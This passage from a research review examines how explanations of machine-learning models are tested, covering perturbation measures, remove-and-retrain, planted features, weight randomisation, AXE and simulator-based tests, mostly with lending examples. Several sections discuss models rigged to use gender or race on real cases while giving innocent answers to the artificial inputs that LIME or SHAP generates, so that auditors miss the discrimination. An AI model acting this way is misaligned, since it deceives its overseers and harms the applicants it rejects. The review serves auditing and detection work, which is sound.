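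Strange scores also occur with text. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, LIME's average sufficiency on a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages was −0.154, which means that the model was, on average, more confident with the few words LIME selected than with the whole passage. Lower is better, so this counts as an excellent score. It might be deserved if the rest of the passage contained evidence against the answer, but the model might also simply be overconfident when given a handful of disconnected words, and the measure cannot distinguish these two cases.

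Damaged inputs also bias comparisons between explanation methods, because many of these methods work by damaging inputs themselves. Rawal and colleagues show this algebraically for measures that, like infidelity, compare the model's responses to altered inputs with what the attribution predicts. For any choice of alterations, some attribution minimises the measure, and it often belongs to an existing method, so the tester's choice of alterations may decide which method does best. If the alterations are random noise and the measure squares the gaps, the best method is LIME. As the noise shrinks towards zero, it becomes the gradient, which is how fast the model's score moves when each input changes very slightly. If the alterations are suitably weighted switches between real and average values, it is SHAP.

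This qualifies LIME's success on comprehensiveness, because LIME learns its scores by deleting words and comprehensiveness tests them the same way. LIME seems to summarise well how those models respond to deletion, but it is less certain that LIME describes how they handle complete texts.

Someone who wants to hide discrimination can exploit the difference between real and artificial inputs. The rigged models that Rawal and colleagues reproduced use gender or race to decide real cases but give innocent answers to the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. They tested whether two perturbation measures would rank a truthful explanation above one that names a harmless feature. One measure, PGI, records how far the output moves when noise is added to the features listed as important in the explanation. The other, PGU, does the same for the unimportant features, where the output should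 not move. PGI ranked the truthful explanation higher in seven of ten tests, and PGU did so in only three. In one test on German credit data, PGI was 0.148 for the harmless feature and 0.032 for the real reason. These are worst cases because the models were designed to deceive, but auditors are employed partly to catch such models.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

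1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the pixels with the highest attributions, say the top 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Since the new network was trained on damaged images, the damage itself should no longer lower its accuracy. If its accuracy is still low, the missing pixels probably contained information it needed. Removing the pixels that a good attribution method ranks as most important should therefore lower accuracy more than removing random pixels. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three image collections, at five levels of removal, and trained five networks for each combination.

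Most of the standard methods looked worse than chance, because removing the pixels they ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. With 90% of the pixels removed from ImageNet images, accuracy was 63.53% for random removal, 66.75% for gradients, 68.20% for integrated gradients and 70.38% for guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine attributions from 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better. When they used gradients, accuracy fell to 11.09% and 10.41%, respectively.

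The claim that popular methods are no better than random needs qualification. Attributions have signs, and a pixel with a large negative number counts strongly against the model's decision. Hooker and colleagues ranked the raw numbers, so removing the "top" 90% leaves the most negative pixels in place, and these may be very informative. Their results for Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, fit this reading. Networks trained on only the tenth of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest reached 62.64% accuracy, and networks trained on the lowest tenth reached 60.30%, compared with about 38% for a random tenth. When the researchers squared the numbers first to remove the signs, the standard methods did slightly better than random, which is still a poor result.

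The Birdsnap figures also show the same kind of reversal as our three words. Networks that saw only the top tenth were more accurate with integrated gradients (62.64%) than with VarGrad (55.03%), so this test favours integrated gradients, as sufficiency might. When the top nine-tenths were missing, accuracy was 60.30% for integrated gradients and 9.23% for VarGrad, which heavily favours VarGrad, as comprehensiveness might. Hooker and colleagues preferred the removal test because it separated the methods more clearly. That makes the test more convenient, but it doesn't show that removal is closer to what "faithful" means.

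### Is it still the same model?

The main objection to ROAR is that it measures the accuracy of retrained networks rather than the model whose decision is being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on a different attribution technique, however, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

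Suppose a lender's model relies on postcodes, and postcodes closely track debt in the lender's data. An explanation that names the postcode is true of this model. But if we remove postcodes and retrain, the new model can learn to use debt instead and lose little accuracy, so ROAR would give the true explanation a low score. This is the same problem as with word B, but retraining makes it worse because the new model can learn to use substitutes that the original ignored. Hooker and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy at many levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop once the last copy of the information is gone. That would show that the data contain duplicates, but not which of them the original model used.

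*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised for a 2026 workshop) gives a small example of the opposite error. The input is two coin flips, and the right answer is always the first coin. The model sometimes relies on the first coin and sometimes on the second, and an accurate attribution marks whichever coin it used. ROAR gives a better score to an attribution that always marks the first coin, even though that attribution contains no information about the model, because removing the first coin always destroys the information about the right answer.

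Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data has a related weakness. They generated examples with 16 features, only four of which carried any trace of the answer, and tested a ranking that put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as those features were removed, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. They took this as proof that retraining is necessary. But in their formula, the 12 features share a source of noise with the other four, and a linear model does best if it uses them to cancel that noise. The trained model therefore did depend on the 12 features, as the test without retraining indicated. The result with retraining (ROAR) was correct about the data, in which those features carry no trace of the answer, but not about this model.

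A second problem is that the shape of the removed area affects accuracy. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph largely repeat each other, so removing scattered pixels loses little, while removing a solid patch can remove a whole object. Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing pixels from CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, neither of which uses any information about the model. With half of the pixels removed at random, the retrained network was right 70.99% of the time, compared with 28.15% when a random rectangle of the same area was removed. At 90% removal, the figures were 61.95% and 5.33%.

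They then blurred ordinary attributions, which produces more solid patches. Blurring cannot add information about the model, because it uses only the attribution, but one kind of blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. The same blurs improved results about as often (78 and 76) on ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such distortions. These counts show only the direction of the change, and some of the differences were small. Still, they cast doubt on the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, since Hooker and colleagues had noticed that both tended to remove whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that its own method did as well as two smoother rivals on ROAR once its attributions had been smoothed too.

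Many people who need to test an explanation also cannot retrain the model. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets for their experiments. A lender that uses a commercial language model has no access to its training data and could not afford to train it again. Even if the lender could retrain it, the test would be of the new model, and the applicant wants to know about the one that refused the loan.

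### What newer work proposes

Recent work mostly keeps the explained model unchanged and tries to make the changes to the input fairer. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) deals with language models that write text one word at a time. Some measures remove more of a word the higher its attribution is, so they remove more of the text when testing a method that gives high attributions to many words than one that gives them to a few. The two methods' scores differ partly for that reason. The paper corrects for how much information each method is expected to remove. This makes the comparison fairer, but the model still has to process text unlike its training data.

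*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* instead repeats its tests with two kinds of perturbation and measures how much the choice affects the scores. It also looks for the smallest change that makes the model choose a different class, so it doesn't have to decide in advance how many pixels to remove. Repeating a test this way is sensible, because if two methods swap places when grey pixels replace blurred ones, their ranking is unreliable. An unchanged ranking is weaker evidence of reliability, since both replacements are artificial. Song and colleagues similarly recommend reporting how smooth the attributions are alongside the ROAR score, so that readers can see whether smoothness might explain the result.

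A more radical proposal is to use no damaged inputs. Rawal and colleagues argue that a test should depend only on how the model behaves on realistic data, a principle behind their own measure, AXE. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, had earlier defined a version of sufficiency that follows the same principle. If an explanation points to some property of the input, it should hold for other real inputs with that property:

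sufficiency = the probability that the model gives the same decision to another real input to which the explanation applies

Suppose the model refused an applicant "because the debt ratio is above 43%". The tester collects real applications with a ratio above 43% and counts how many the model refused. If it refused 95 out of 100, the sufficiency is 0.95. The applications are complete, with no information removed for the test. This test is also close to Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that an explanation contain a general law, except that the law may have exceptions, which lower the sufficiency score.

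The answer depends on whose applications the tester collects. Dasgupta and colleagues accept this and think it unavoidable. An explanation of an animal recogniser, for example, can ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. A lender that moves into a new market would have to test its explanations again. The method also needs explanations that apply to many cases. If an explanation lists every detail of an application, no other applicant will match it, so the tester will have nothing to count.

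More seriously, counting real cases does not show what the model's decision depends on. People with high debt ratios may also tend to have low incomes. If the model uses only income, it will refuse most applicants with high debt ratios, and an explanation that cites the debt ratio will score highly even though it is false. To separate the two factors, the tester needs applicants with high debt ratios and high incomes, who may be rare. Otherwise the tester has to change one figure while holding the other fixed, which is the perturbation test again.

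Changing the input is most convincing as a test when the altered input is as natural as the original. Arcuschin and colleagues' paired loan applications replaced one ordinary sentence about religion with another, so the model received a complete application both times. A tester could similarly change a debt ratio from 48% to 30% and adjust the monthly payments to match. If the refusal then becomes an approval, the decision depended on the applicant's debts, and the result can't be explained by a strange form or by the model falling back on another figure for debt. But this only works when somebody can say what a natural alternative would be, which is much harder for a single pixel or the word "not" than for a debt ratio.

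## Can an explanation be checked against a known right answer?

Perturbation tests are hard to interpret because the tester does not know the true reason for the model's decision. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on data that pushes it to rely on one feature, then checking whether that feature appears in an explanation of the model's decisions. The planted feature serves as ground truth, the known right answer about how the model decides.

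A lender could create a known right answer by changing the outcome to "refused" in its old loan records wherever an application mentions both a caravan and a dentist. A model trained on the altered records should learn to refuse such applicants. An explanation that cites the debt ratio for one of these refusals is probably wrong.

### Staining the training data

Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, developed this idea for models that sort reviews into positive and negative. Their procedure has four steps:

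1. Pick two words at random from the vocabulary.
2. Find every training review that contains both words, and give all of them whichever label is rarer in that group.
3. Train a model on the altered reviews. Continue only if its predictions match the planted rule for at least 90% of the new reviews that contain both words.
4. Explain the model's decisions on test reviews whose label the rule reverses, and count how many of the planted words are among the top *b* words in each explanation.

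The score is the share of planted words that the explanation finds:

recall = planted words among the top *b* ÷ all planted words

The last step uses only reversed labels because the planted words are most likely to be the real reason in those cases. If a customer plainly hated a phone but the model calls the review positive, the rule is probably the reason.

Sippy and colleagues trained five types of model on reviews of films, phones and books, using five random word pairs for each combination of model and dataset. The models matched the planted rule 95% of the time on average. The researchers compared LIME and SHAP with a much simpler "greedy" method, which looks for the words whose deletion changes the output most. On most of the opaque models, the greedy method found the planted words at least as well as LIME and SHAP. It did worse than both on decision trees, which are simple enough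 for people to read.

The researchers were surprised because the greedy method ignores combinations of words, and the planted rule depends on a combination of two. But the method may have been well suited to this rule, which applies only when both words are present, so deleting either one stops it from applying. A rule that applied when either word was present would have been a harder test, because it would still apply after one was deleted.

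### Does the model use the planted feature?

A model can match the planted rule without using the planted words. If every review that mentions a caravan also mentions camping, a model can match a rule about "caravan" by using "camping" instead. An explanation that correctly names "camping" would then get a low score.

Sippy and colleagues address this by repeating the test with many random word pairs. They argue that such bad luck will affect all explanation methods equally, so the scores are fair as comparisons, though not as absolute measures. This is only partly right. Suppose two words always appear together, and the model relies on the planted one in half of the runs. A perfectly faithful method will find the planted word half the time, but so will a method that picks one of the two words at random, and more runs won't distinguish them.

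The problem was probably small in their experiments. The strongest correlation between any two words in their datasets was 0.62. They also checked decision trees and logistic regression, whose real reasons can be inspected, and found that the planted words were always among the most important. We have to infer that this was also true of the opaque models.

With images, researchers can test more directly whether the model has adopted the planted feature. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model trained to sort pictures of dogs, ships and cars, with a small patch added to some of the dog pictures in the training data. As the share of patched dogs increased, the model made more mistakes on ships with the patch and on dogs without it, as we would expect if it treated the patch as a sign of a dog. More of the pixels rated most important in the explanations also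 fell inside the patch.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a cue in a growing share of the training images and measures the model's accuracy on clean images, which lack the cue. The more the model depends on the cue, the worse it should do on clean images, and the less importance an explanation should give to the real contents of the picture. For the paper's own explanation method, the correlation between clean accuracy and the importance given to real contents was 0.85 on photographs of celebrities and 0.82 on everyday scenes. This test is stricter than checking whether the explanation identifies the cue, because the attributions have to change with the model's reliance on it. But the experiment used only four levels of planting, and a high correlation across levels doesn't show that the attributions are right for any single picture.

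### Models built by hand

Researchers can be sure that a model uses the planted feature if they set its weights themselves instead of training it. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of small neural networks built this way, each with one kind of behaviour that might mislead an attribution method. In one network, the importance of a number depends on a category, as a credit model might weigh salary differently for old and young applicants. Another is modelled on a patient whose normal temperature would usually be reassuring, but not if they have just taken a drug that lowers fever. In a third, a value of zero matters, as a heart rate of zero would, but some attribution methods may give the feature no importance because its value is zero.

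The benchmark compares each attribution with the number implied by the known weights. It also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular library implements attribution methods. People would be unlikely to find this discrepancy by looking at explanations of an ordinary model.

Even when we know every weight, somebody has to decide what number a feature deserves. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the true importance of part *j* of an input as the drop in the model's output when that part is gone:

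gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part *j*)

An earlier benchmark uses computer-generated birds, from which researchers can remove a wing without leaving a hole in the picture. A later study extends the benchmark to black-and-white images, tables and time series. It tests nine widely used attribution methods and reports significant limitations.

Their ground truth also comes from a perturbation test, but on inputs that removal does not damage. This solves the problem of strange inputs but not that of back-ups. Word A in the earlier three-word example would have a "true" importance of zero, because B makes up for its loss. A method that gave A some credit would score lower because of this definition, even if it described the model correctly.

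Planted answers can also test accounts of a network's internal workings. Many researchers study these workings with sparse autoencoders, tools that try to break a network's activations into a large set of simpler signals, only a few active at a time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by mixing 3,200 known signals, about 20 at a time, and checked whether four types of autoencoder could recover them. All four reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of their variation. But three recovered only 7–9% of the signals, mainly those that appeared most often, and the best recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a network's activations while failing to recover most of the signals that make them up.

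### Does success carry over to ordinary models?

A method that finds planted features may still fail on a model trained without them. Researchers plant simple, strong features because the model has to learn them reliably. A lending model trained on real records may combine dozens of weak clues, several of which carry the same information. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that tests with ground truth can only partly validate a method, because no benchmark can cover every realistic situation.

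Korznikov and colleagues' experiment shows that an autoencoder's score can depend heavily on how common each planted signal is. The autoencoder that recovered 43% of the signals had recovered 99.9% in an easier version, where all the signals were equally common. That was the only intended difference in difficulty between the two sets of signals. A benchmark that included only the easier version would have made this type of autoencoder look almost perfect.

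Failure is more informative than success in this test, because if a method can't find a simple rule that the model demonstrably follows, we have little reason to trust it with a subtler one. A lender can make the test more relevant by planting the kind of fault it is worried about. For example, it could train a copy of its model on records with a built-in bias against one religion and check whether the explanations reveal the bias. But, as with ROAR, the tested model is not the one that refused the applicant.

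### Scrambling the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes a check that uses the model being explained and needs no planted feature. Saliency maps are attributions drawn as pictures, with the important pixels highlighted. If a map depends on what the model has learned, it should change when that learning is removed.

To test this, they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. After each step, they explained the same image again and compared the new map with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised the wrong labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation stays the same, it can't have been about the relationship between the scan and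 the diagnosis.

The results fell into three groups:

| Method | What happened when the weights were random |
|---|---|
| Gradients, GradCAM | The maps changed (pass) |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | The maps hardly changed (fail) |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | The maps looked similar, but the signs of the numbers changed |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that gives cleaner pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in an image without using a trained model. With integrated gradients, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately as blocks of the network lost their training, when the signs of the values were taken into account. Someone judging by eye would have missed this change, because the shape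 of a bird was still visible after several blocks had lost their training.

Later work weakened the case against guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the choice of images can cause a method to fail the test. If a picture contains a handwritten digit and nothing else, even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit. The maps for the trained and untrained networks will then look alike, and both may be right. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the right label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one, so it passed. Their evidence is mainly example pictures, but it is enough to show that the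 method's maps depend on the model.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found another flaw in the check. It gives the best scores to maps that have nothing in common before and after scrambling, so random noise scores very well. Gradients tend to be noisy, which may explain some of their success on the check.

Scrambling the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake in a photograph, no later layer can respond to it, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank before and after scrambling, but the check penalises this lack of change. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image instead, guided backpropagation clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking from scrambling. Covering parts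 of an image is a perturbation test with its own faults, so this conflict does not show which ranking is right.

A method that gives the same explanation whatever the model has learned cannot explain that model. This reasoning behind the check still holds, and both groups of critics accept it. But passing the check is weak evidence of faithfulness if noise can also pass, and a method may fail because of the task or because some layers kept their trained weights. Adebayo and colleagues called it a sanity check, and it should not be used to rank methods.

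Randomisation may be more useful for testing the scores that researchers rely on. *Automated interpretability* scores, for example, measure how well a language model can describe what activates each signal in a sparse autoencoder. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders fitted to a language model with random weights can score about as well as those fitted to a trained model. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept key parts of the autoencoder itself at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted edits to the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. If partly random autoencoders score nearly as well, a high score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's real signals.

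### Predicting the decision from similar cases

Most models have no planted feature, and the randomisation check can't tell a good explanation from a mediocre one. Rawal and colleagues designed AXE to score explanations of ordinary models without ground truth or altered inputs. They based it on three principles:

- *Local contextualization*: the measure should not favour the same explanation for every input.
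- *Model relativism*: the measure should not favour the same explanation for every model.
- *On-manifold evaluation*: the score should depend only on how the model behaves on realistic data.

They argue that comparisons with ground truth often break the first two. A common benchmark takes the weights of a simple linear model, say 0.7 and 0.3, as the right answer for every input. Many measures check only whether the explanation puts the features in the right order or gives them the right signs. The same explanation would get the same score if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98, although these models behave very differently. This is a fair objection to crude comparisons, but not to ground truth in general. Lee and colleagues compare the numbers themselves, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues calculate a separate right answer for each input.

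AXE works as follows:

1. Take the explanation of one decision and keep the *n* features with the largest numbers, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the *k* cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Use the model's decisions in those *k* cases to predict its decision in this one.
4. Repeat this for every case, using that case's own explanation, and report the share of correct predictions.

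Suppose an explanation names the debt ratio as the main reason for a refusal. With *n* = 1 and *k* = 5, AXE finds the five applicants with the closest debt ratios. If the model refused four of them, AXE correctly predicts a refusal. If the explanation had named the applicant's date of birth, the five applicants with the closest birth dates would probably have had mixed results, and the prediction would have been little better than a guess.

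Rawal and colleagues applied AXE to the four conflicting explanations in the diabetes case. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. They conclude that SHAP's explanation is the most useful for predicting the model's output. However, the difference between SHAP and integrated gradients appears to come from one neighbouring patient. AXE also ignores signs, so it can't settle these two methods' disagreement about body-mass index. Reversing every sign in SHAP's explanation would leave its score at 1.0.

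The best evidence for AXE comes from models rigged so that LIME and SHAP miss their discrimination. AXE ranked the truthful explanation above the misleading ones in all ten tests, which neither PGI nor PGU did. In one test on German credit data, the explanation that named gender scored 1.00 and the one that named a harmless feature scored 0.68. The rigging cannot affect AXE in the same way, because AXE uses no artificial inputs.

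These tests were also easy because the rigged models decide real cases by gender or race alone, so one feature predicts almost every decision. A model that weighs twenty features would be a harder test. Although AXE works without ground truth, the researchers could count its successes only because they knew the real reason for the decisions, which the attack had built into the models.

AXE also shares a weakness with Dasgupta and colleagues' version of sufficiency, because it measures what predicts the decision rather than what the decision depends on. An auditor could not tell from AXE whether a model used religion or a postcode that closely tracks it.

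### Models that agree but decide differently

This weakness matters most when a lender has several models that perform equally well, which researchers call a Rashomon set. One model may rely on debt and another on postcodes, and the lender might hope to use explanations to choose between them.

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue that a good measure should reveal such differences. Their example is two linear models that make similar predictions, one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the other with 0.5 and 0.3. Measures that compare only the order or signs of the features would give the same explanation the best score for both, although the first feature matters relatively more in the first model. The paper also presents the rigged models as a Rashomon set, because they make nearly the same decisions on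 real data as an openly discriminatory model. Its results come from the 2025 experiment, so this follow-up adds an argument but no new evidence about AXE.

AXE can separate models only if they disagree about some case in the dataset. It uses only the recorded cases, the model's decisions and the explanation, so if two models make the same decision in every recorded case, any given explanation gets the same score for both. The paper claims only that AXE can distinguish models in the set that make different predictions.

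The two lending programs described earlier agreed on every application anyone had tried, so AXE would give "because of the postcode" the same score for both, although it is true of only one. To tell them apart without looking inside them, the lender needs an application on which they disagree, and may have to invent one, such as an applicant with little debt in a postcode where most people have a lot.

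## Can another model stand in for the human user?

Perturbation tests and planted features show at most whether an explanation is true of the model. To measure the explanation's usefulness without people, researchers can run a simulatability test in which another model, the simulator, replaces the human participant. They give the simulator what a participant would see, once with the explanation and once without it, and compare how accurately it predicts the original model's decisions on new cases.

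How much we can learn about people from the result depends partly on the simulator. A small model trained from scratch learns only from the data the researcher gives it, whereas a large language model has already learned a great deal about debt, film reviews and dentists.

### Simulators trained from scratch

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained small neural networks as simulators and compared them with people on three tasks. Their method, SimEvals, has three steps:

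1. Collect cases with a known right answer. Each case contains what a participant would see: the input, the explanation and sometimes the model's output.
2. Train the simulator on some of these cases. This corresponds to the practice round of a user study, in which participants learn whether their answers were right.
3. Test the simulator on new cases. Then repeat the process with a fresh simulator for each kind of explanation.

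Their "what if" task used furniture prices. Participants saw an item's height, length and the price a model had given it, and had to say whether a longer version would cost more. Those who received an explanation also saw an importance score for each measurement. As length increased, prices either rose and then fell, or fell and then rose. The researchers trained a separate pricing model for every item, so the turning point varied and memorising one rule would not help.

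LIME suits this question because it fits a simple linear model to the pricing model's behaviour around the item, and the slope of that linear model gives the answer. SHAP instead shows how much the item's length added to its price compared with other lengths. A table near the most expensive length can have a positive SHAP value even if making it longer would lower its price. The researchers also tried a GAM, a simple model that adds up a separate amount for each measurement, so these amounts can serve as the explanation.

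They recruited 80 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 20 for each condition. Everyone answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it.

| Explanation | Simulator, 4 training cases | Simulator, 1,000 training cases | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 92.9% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 56.3% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 56.0% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 52.1% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

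LIME was clearly the best explanation for both the simulator and people, and its advantage among people was statistically significant. However, the simulator was almost perfect with LIME, while people were right about seven times in ten. People's results varied widely because many worked out how to use the scores and others never did.

The small gaps in the simulator's results did not appear in people's results. SHAP raised the simulator's accuracy by about five points, but people with SHAP scored seven points lower than people with no explanation. That difference could easily be due to chance, as could the differences between GAM and the other two.

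The second task was to detect a fault in a model's training data. The models predicted people's incomes from census records, and in the training data for some models, the researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age. Simulators and people saw explanations for 1,000 records at a time. The simulator's accuracy was 100% with both SHAP and GAM, 75.9% with LIME and 67.3% with only the models' predictions. People, again 20 per condition, reached 67.4% with SHAP, 64.4% with GAM, 48.0% with LIME and 40.7% with only the predictions. SHAP and GAM did significantly better than the other two conditions, but the difference between LIME and the predictions alone was not significant.

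For the third task, forward simulation, Chen and colleagues used the results of a 2020 user study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal. Participants had predicted a model's output correctly 70.7% of the time without an explanation, 75.8% with Anchors (which gives a rule for the decision) and 81.9% with LIME. Only the improvement with LIME was statistically significant. The simulators' accuracy followed the same order, at 88.7%, 93.7% and 100%.

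These results support using a simulator to find large differences between explanations, but not to estimate how well people will do or to choose between explanations with similar scores. Chen and colleagues still regard a study with people as the gold standard, and propose using simulators to decide which explanations are worth including in one.

Even large gaps can depend on how the researcher sets up the test. When Chen and colleagues cut the share of high earners affected by the fault in the census data to 5%, the simulator's accuracy with GAM fell to 59%, slightly below its accuracy with LIME. The type of simulator matters too. On the furniture task, Chen and colleagues replaced the neural network with LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. With 16 training cases, about as many as people had, LightGBM scored 48% with every explanation. It needed 64 cases before LIME raised its accuracy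 to 99.6%.

Pilots of the human studies also revealed problems that tests with a simulator would not have revealed, because extra measurements or confusing instructions may not affect a trained network. People struggled when an item had three or more measurements, so the final version had only two. Several participants took a positive importance score to mean that a longer item would cost more, so the researchers shortened the instructions to avoid suggesting this.

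Earlier research had already found that tests with models and tests with people can give different results. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 test in which Danish Pruthi and others measured how much a student model learned from a teacher model's explanations. The results differed significantly from Pruthi and colleagues' own user study, although they had not designed the automatic test to imitate it.

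### When the explanation gives the answer away

Suppose a lender's letters mention debt after every refusal and income after every approval, regardless of what the lender's model used. A simulator or an attentive person would learn this pattern from a few examples and predict every decision, without learning anything about how the model decides. Researchers call this leakage, which means that the reader can tell the decision from the explanation alone.

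In Hase and Bansal's forward-simulation task, the LIME explanation leaked information about the answer, because it included the output of the simple model that LIME fits, which estimates what participants had to predict. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with only LIME's weights. After 1,000 training cases, the simulator scored 96.3%, compared with 100% with the full explanation and 88.7% with none, so the weights alone gave about two-thirds of the full explanation's advantage. After 16 cases, they gave only a third. SHAP also leaks the answer, because anyone can add up its values to recover the model's output.

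*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a correction for explanations written in words. Researchers had mostly scored such explanations by how many phrases they shared with human-written ones. This measures plausibility and can reward the wrong explanation. If the right answer is A but the model chose B, an explanation that argues for A will resemble the human one more closely, even though it doesn't explain why the model chose B.

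Hase and colleagues instead trained a language model called T5 to predict the explained model's answers. It makes three predictions for each case: from the input and the explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If the prediction from the explanation alone is correct, the case counts as leaking. The score, LAS, is then:

gain = correct with input and explanation − correct with input alone (each 1 or 0)

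LAS = ½ × (average gain in leaking cases + average gain in non-leaking cases)

Suppose 100 loan decisions come with explanations, and 80 of the explanations leak. In those 80 cases, the simulator gets 56 right from the application alone and all 80 with the explanation, a gain in accuracy of 0.30. In the other 20, it goes from 12 right to 13, a gain of 0.05. The uncorrected gain across all 100 cases is 0.25. LAS is the average of the two groups' gains, weighted equally, which is 0.175.

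The researchers don't consider leakage a fault in itself. They estimate that explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on commonsense questions and about 97% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. It would be hard, for example, to give an applicant a good reason for a refusal without revealing that the application had been refused.

The correction has weaknesses, however. If 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of the score, so the score will be unstable unless the dataset is very large. LAS also reduces the reward for leakage without removing it, because an explanation that merely repeats the decision still earns credit in the leaking group whenever the simulator would otherwise have guessed wrong. When there are only two possible decisions, a simulator will often guess correctly from an explanation that contains no information, so some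 cases will count as leaking by luck.

Researchers can also use an automatic score to train models to write explanations that do well on it. Hase and colleagues trained models to write explanations that helped the simulator, with a penalty for simply restating the answer, and this raised LAS in some settings. Explanations tuned this way may help T5 more than they help people.

### Simulators that already know the task

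A language model can act as a simulator without special training because it can read the same instructions as a person. Researchers can use it with any explanation that can be put into words. *ConSim* (2025) used language models as simulators for concept-based explanations, which describe a network's internal signals using words associated with them. In a model that guesses occupations from short biographies, one signal might be described by the words "dentistry" and "teeth" and count in favour of "dentist".

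The simulator reads a description of the task. Depending on the condition, it may also see 20 texts with the explained model's answers, an explanation, or both. It then predicts the explained model's answers to 20 new texts, which come without explanations. The researchers chose the texts so that the explained model answered half of them correctly. A simulator that ignored the explained model and always gave the right label would therefore score about 0.5.

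Poché and Jourdan, who had also worked on ConSim, repeated the experiment with colleagues in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), using different explained models and four newer simulators, each with no more than 15 billion parameters. They used six datasets and also tested feature attributions and short written reasons. The ranking of concept methods broadly matched the original one. But when the simulator could see the names of the classes, explanations made little difference. For three of the four simulators, concept explanations typically added one to three percentage points. Attributions gave a significant improvement for only one simulator, and written reasons for none. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly did worse with explanations than without them.

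The simulators did surprisingly well without explanations. On several datasets they scored above 0.7 after seeing only the task description and the class names. Agreeing with the explained model on every text it got right would contribute only 0.5 to that score. The other 0.2 has to come from texts the model got wrong, so the simulators must have made at least 40% of the same mistakes. Perhaps the same ambiguous texts mislead both the simulators and the model.

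On IMDB film reviews, the simulators classified the reviews themselves instead of predicting the explained model's answers. Without examples of those answers, they gave the true label more than 90% of the time but agreed with the explained model on only about half of the reviews. They made almost no progress in predicting where that model would go wrong.

A language model would probably predict a refusal for a loan applicant whose debt payments take up 48% of their income, whatever the lender's letter said.

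Poché and colleagues' shortcut hypothesis is that the simulator relies mainly on its prior knowledge of the task, and the explanation changes little. They found several signs of it. Predictions from different versions of the prompt, including one with no examples or explanations, agreed 77–90% of the time. Instructing the simulator to reproduce another classifier's answers, even when its own would differ, generally lowered its score.

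The quality of the explanation also seemed to have little effect on the simulator's score. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's main concept for "dentist" consisted of words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", and the method listed this concept as counting against that class. Another method's concept included "Dentistry" and "teeth". The simulator's average score was 0.712 with each method.

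This doesn't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations. The explanation that dentists' biographies mention teeth may be accurate and still give a language model no new information. Explanations helped most with short comments labelled by emotion, where the simulator had to distinguish classes such as anger and annoyance. This result is consistent with the shortcut hypothesis, because the simulator's own knowledge helped less there, but it is also consistent with explanations of easier tasks containing little information.

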